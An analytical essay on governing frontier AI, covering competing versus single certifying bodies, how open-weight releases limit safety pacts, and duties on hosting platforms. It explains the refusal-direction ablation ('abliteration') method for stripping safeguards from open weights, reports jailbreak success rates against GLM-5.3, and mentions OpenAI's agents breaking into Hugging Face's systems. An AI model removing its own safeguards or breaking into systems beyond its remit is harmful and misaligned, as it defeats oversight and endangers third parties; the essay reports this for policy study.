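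In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed an earlier, compulsory version of the idea, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Under Ball's version, a developer could decline and face the ordinary courts instead.

Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which developers flock to the most lenient body. The safeguards need to be strong because a seal would protect its holder from lawsuits even if nobody believed it. This would remove a restraint in Lerner and Tirole's model, where a sponsor cannot go to the weakest certifier because a seal is worthless unless the public believes it.

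Suppose the protection is worth 20 to a developer, and following the rules costs 10 under a strict body and 4 under a lenient one. The developer gains 10 from the strict body and 16 from the lenient one, so it picks the latter. To reverse the choice, the government would have to be ready to withdraw the lenient body's license, and with it the developer's protection. If the chance of that is above 30%, the lenient body is worth less than 10 and the developer prefers the strict one. The overseeing agency therefore has to be good at spotting lax supervision. Ball doubts that government can itself regulate frontier AI well, but comparing several supervisors' results may be easier than writing the rules, particularly after an accident that some of them prevented and others did not.

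Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, describes the plans that the heads of three leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, published over five weeks in the summer of 2026. All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei asked for a federal agency that could block a release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

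A single body prevents forum shopping within its territory, but it makes everyone depend on one set of tests. Suppose five developers' models share a flaw and any supervisor has a 10% chance of missing it. With one supervisor, the chance that all five models go on sale with the flaw is 10%. With five supervisors, each checking one model and making unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one misses it rises to 41%. The single body is better if one unsafe release could cause a catastrophe. Several bodies are better if the harm stays small until the flaw is widespread, or if a supervisor that finds the flaw quickly warns the others. This comparison assumes that all the supervisors are equally careful, but competition for clients could change how careful they are.

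The two arrangements need different protections.

| Danger | Safeguards for competing bodies | Safeguards for a single body |
|---|---|---|
| The standards are too low | A legal minimum that applies to every body | A public authority that must approve the rules |
| Developers influence their supervisor | Limits on switching, and disclosure of every failed application | Fees fixed by law, and a board on which developers are a minority |
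| The rules favor large companies | A right for new bodies to apply for a license | Votes for smaller developers, and a way to appeal |
| Nobody notices poor supervision | Repeat checks by government, which can withdraw a license | Published reasons for decisions, and access for outside testers |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly modeling their body on the one that oversees American brokers, which already has two of these safeguards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve that body's rules, and brokers can appeal to the commission against its penalties. An AI version that started without government oversight would lack both safeguards, and it would set standards for the whole industry on the authority of three companies that compete with the rest of it.

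A single American body would also leave developers with other forums abroad. Mistral could still go to a European body and Zhipu to a Chinese one, and an American developer that disliked a ruling at home might release its model abroad first. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei would need other governments to recognize the American body's decisions, and the table at the start of this section suggests that could be hard. Four of the six companies that signed in Washington did not sign in Paris six weeks later, even though the Paris text bound them to very little.

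Gujarat's audits suggest a way to keep several supervisors without letting developers choose among them. The auditors were separate private businesses with their own staff and methods, but for two years they did not have to compete for the factories' favor. A government could license several private bodies, as Ball proposes, but assign each developer to one at random and reassign them every few years. It could then try different methods and compare the results without worrying that the easiest clients had all gone to the same supervisor. Developers would like this less than Ball's plan, and some would decline to opt in, so the government might have to offer more generous legal protection to keep them.

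## Developers who release model weights

When a supervisor finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can fix the model, restrict it or switch it off. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this to copies that others have downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing weights permanently ends a developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Many terms that a convener can negotiate with a closed laboratory therefore have little force for an open-weight developer after release.

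### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a user with the weights can easily undo this. They ran harmful and harmless requests through 13 open-weight models and averaged the internal activity for each kind. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, that represents refusal in the model. If x is the model's internal state and r has length 1, replacing x with x − (r·x)r removes the refusal and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. An engineer can build the same change into the weights, which hobbyists call abliteration, and the altered model keeps nearly all its other abilities.

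Researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Staged access means letting a few trusted users try a model before everyone else. Zhipu said in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during those two weeks, and Zhipu then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organizations to register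 before using their most capable hacking models.

The shutdown promise that developers made in the Paris Call has the same limit. It covers only operations "within their control", which for an open-weight developer are those on its own servers.

### How much time a pact buys

Suppose closed laboratories agree to hold back a dangerous capability for a year, and an open-weight developer outside the pact is six months behind them. The developer publishes a model with the same capability after six months, so the pact has delayed the capability's availability by about six months. For the rest of the year, the laboratories give up sales without keeping the capability from anyone.

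More generally, the time bought is

T = min(D, g₁ + h₁, g₂ + h₂, …),

where D is the length of the pact, g is how far each outside developer trails the closed laboratories, and h is how long that developer waits before publishing. The least restrictive developer able to match the capability sets the limit, however many others have signed.

The latest measurement shortens the six months considerably. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If neither developer waits before publishing, a one-year pact among closed laboratories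 has these results:

| Open-weight developers outside the pact | Time bought |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American | About 3 months |
| American only | About 6 months |
| None | 12 months |

Recruiting every Chinese developer would roughly double the time, while recruiting only the American ones would add nothing.

These figures depend on several assumptions, including that the gap stays the same size. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A pact that began just before such a release would gain less time.

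Another assumption is that the score measures the capability the pact covers. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can train models on material that resembles a public test. A pact about hacking might therefore still provide about six months of delay.

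Outside developers also might not advance as quickly if the closed laboratories withheld their models, though the arithmetic assumes they would. In the foreword to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, the committees' chairmen write that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities. Nobody can collect outputs from an unreleased model, so a pact could lengthen the gap it depends on.

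An open-weight developer might not release the weights of its next model. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service, although Alibaba had published the weights of earlier Qwen models. The House chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Limiting access in either way would extend the time gained without any developer having to join a safety agreement.

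### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something like a one-company pact in April 2026. It gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so the defenders' head start lasted less than five months. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports one comparison in which Zhipu's model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

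Five months helps only if people install the security fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers fear open ones. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This weakens the case for a ban, though investigators often take longer than a month to identify an attacker's tools. The House chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by DeepSeek, an older line of Chinese open-weight models. The break-ins suggest that criminals will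 use such models, but not that they needed the newest one.

### Conveners that open-weight developers accept

Chinese open-weight developers have signed safety agreements with both foreign and domestic conveners. Zhipu was one of the 16 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024. But the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, was a poor fit for Zhipu's business because the security provisions cover only "unreleased model weights". The text also defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer three months behind could argue that the commitments don't apply to its models. That reading would exempt most of the models that limit what a pact can achieve.

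In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A research institute under China's industry ministry runs the alliance's secretariat. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by simulating attacks, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models, and invest in research on frontier risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. The Chinese commitments did not include the Seoul requirement to set a risk threshold and stop if a model reaches it, and people outside China can see little of how the companies have kept their promises.

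Chinese developers already have reason to stay on good terms with the ministry behind the alliance, so the alliance could probably get them to accept a waiting period more easily than a Western convener such as Paris or Washington could. But a foreign laboratory would want evidence that they were observing the waiting period.

Open weights make some of that evidence easier to obtain. Anyone can test a published model without asking its developer, so a convener could check compliance without an auditor whom the developer chose and paid. Governments have begun this kind of testing. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the British institute's joint work with its American counterpart on a Moonshot model. It appeared on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Tests after publication can still show that a developer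 broke a promise, but they come too late to prevent the release.

In the West, open-weight developers have conveners that share their views. In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with about 50 companies, universities and other organizations to promote open AI. The Linux Foundation provides a neutral legal home for software that rival companies develop together. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. The foundation then persuaded about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to each pay at least $100,000 a year for three years to maintain the neglected software they all used.

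None of those companies had to hold back a product. The Linux Foundation would find it harder to ask developers to delay a model, since its members value it as a champion of openness. If it did ask, members would have little reason to suspect a plot against open models. In July 2026, the foundation was among 32 companies and organizations that asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

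Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing model weights, so it can set conditions for developers who want to reach its users, whereas the AI Alliance can mostly only persuade them. Hugging Face also releases its own models and signed the Paris Call.

### The Paris Call's clause on open weights

In the Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call, developers acknowledge the risk "posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". They recognize the importance of addressing it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development" for research, innovation and safety. They don't promise any specific action, such as testing an altered version of a model or delaying the release of a dangerous model's weights.

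The clause had to suit companies with very different practices. Of the ten on the Canadian list, eight have published the weights of at least one model: Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI. The other two, Anthropic and Synthesia, keep their models on their own servers. Not all eight depend on publishing weights. OpenAI publishes smaller models and keeps its strongest ones closed, while Mistral has built much of its reputation on open releases.

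The list does not include Moonshot, Zhipu or Amazon. Even a strict clause would not have bound the developers whose models now determine how soon a capability becomes publicly available.

### Whether closed laboratories would burden their open rivals

A rule that restricted dangerous models to approved users would prevent Zhipu from releasing the weights of those models, as it usually does, while Anthropic could still charge approved users and might gain some of Zhipu's customers. This rule is therefore more likely than rules on audits or incident reports to raise suspicion that a rival convener is using the agreement for its own benefit.

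Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both claims may be true of different targets, since a technology company with skilled engineers gains a lot from a free model, while a small hospital may gain nothing until someone turns the model into a product.

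These are reasons to write the terms carefully, but they don't justify exempting open models entirely. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking ability of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. If a pact exempted open models, its three-month limit would remain in place, and the closed laboratories would have less reason to wait next time.

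One compromise is to let an open-weight developer publish anything not much more dangerous than what is already public. This avoids punishing a developer for a capability that anyone can already download. But if each release could be 5% more capable than the last, ten releases would raise the public level by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without breaking the rule. So the convener would also need a fixed ceiling that didn't rise with each release.

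### Separate terms in one agreement

One way to include open-weight developers is to give them their own terms in an agreement that everyone signs. The EU's AI Act already does something similar by exempting developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation requirements, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Most controls disappear when a model's weights are released, so the terms of an agreement would have to apply beforehand. A developer could test how dangerous its model would be if someone misused it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of the level at which its own rules required stronger safeguards. A developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien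 and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without certain biological texts resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterward, though they could still use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because the same knowledge helps a model write and repair software.

A waiting period would be the simplest term. A developer could first sell access through its own servers and publish the weights later, earning some income and watching for misuse in the meantime. In the formula above, each day the Chinese developers waited would give everyone another day, up to 84 days. After that, Amazon's model would arrive first, so gaining more time would require Amazon to wait too.

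Waiting could still put the developer at a serious disadvantage. If Moonshot delayed every release by 84 days, its open models would be about as far behind as Amazon's are now. The House committees list performance close to the frontier as one of the three things that attract American companies to Chinese models, along with low cost and the ability to customize them. Delaying only the models that exceed a danger threshold would hurt the developer much less, but somebody else would have to test whether a model exceeds it.

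### Two conveners that recognize each other

Open-weight developers could instead have their own convener, and each convener would accept compliance with the other's rules as sufficient. For instance, the AI Industry Alliance could oversee Chinese developers while a Western body oversaw the others. Each developer would answer to a convener it trusted, and none would have to sign a text drafted by a competitor or a hostile government.

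This arrangement is only as protective as the laxer convener's rules. If the Western body required a six-month wait and the Chinese body required one month, a capability would become public about four months after the closed laboratories reached it, with three months for the gap and one for the wait. Western developers would reasonably complain that five of their six months achieved nothing. Mutual recognition would need a shared minimum wait and a shared test, so the conveners would have to negotiate their own agreement.

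Politics in Washington makes that difficult. The headline of the press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. The report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Zhipu is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

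According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and guests or hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run, and thinks replacing one could take six months.

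Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, because both download the weights and run them on computers other than the developer's. Companies like these can't pressure Alibaba the way the computer makers pressured the DVD camps, since Alibaba would lose no revenue if Airbnb stopped using its models. That may change, because the House chairmen say new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate terms.

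Congress has so far preferred competing with the Chinese developers to negotiating with them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. Better American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they could also shorten a pact. If Amazon caught up with Moonshot, recruiting the Chinese developers would no longer lengthen the pact unless Amazon joined too.

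After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, American companies became wary of attending standards meetings with it, in case sharing technical information there counted as an export. The department exempted standards work in 2020 and extended the exemption to other listed companies in 2022. A standards body might therefore be able to bring Zhipu and OpenAI together to agree on how to test a model, even if no politician could host them. The exemption covers only less sensitive technology, so they probably could not exchange details of what a dangerous model had done.

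### Duties on hosting platforms

A convener could also work through the websites that distribute weights. Hugging Face could refuse to host a very capable model until it had seen safety test results, hold the model for a waiting period, or label copies with the safeguards removed. These measures would reach developers who hadn't signed an agreement. They would also help companies that don't know which model they are using, since users often rename and alter a model before passing it on.

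In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. To prevent this, a host has to check a model before it is first uploaded rather than wait for complaints.

Developers can also release weights without using Hugging Face. Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, and Mistral released its Mixtral model in December 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network with no central host. Duties on Hugging Face alone would mostly stop casual users, who want a model that is easy to find, but would do little to stop a criminal group or a government, which would need only one copy from any source.

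Many people who use large open-weight models have to rent the hardware to run them. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter the weights alone fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The companies that rent out the hardware could check for models whose safeguards have been removed. Three of the largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have already signed safety agreements as developers. But they would have to inspect what their customers run, which customers who chose open weights for privacy would dislike, and a smaller provider abroad could advertise that it does not inspect.
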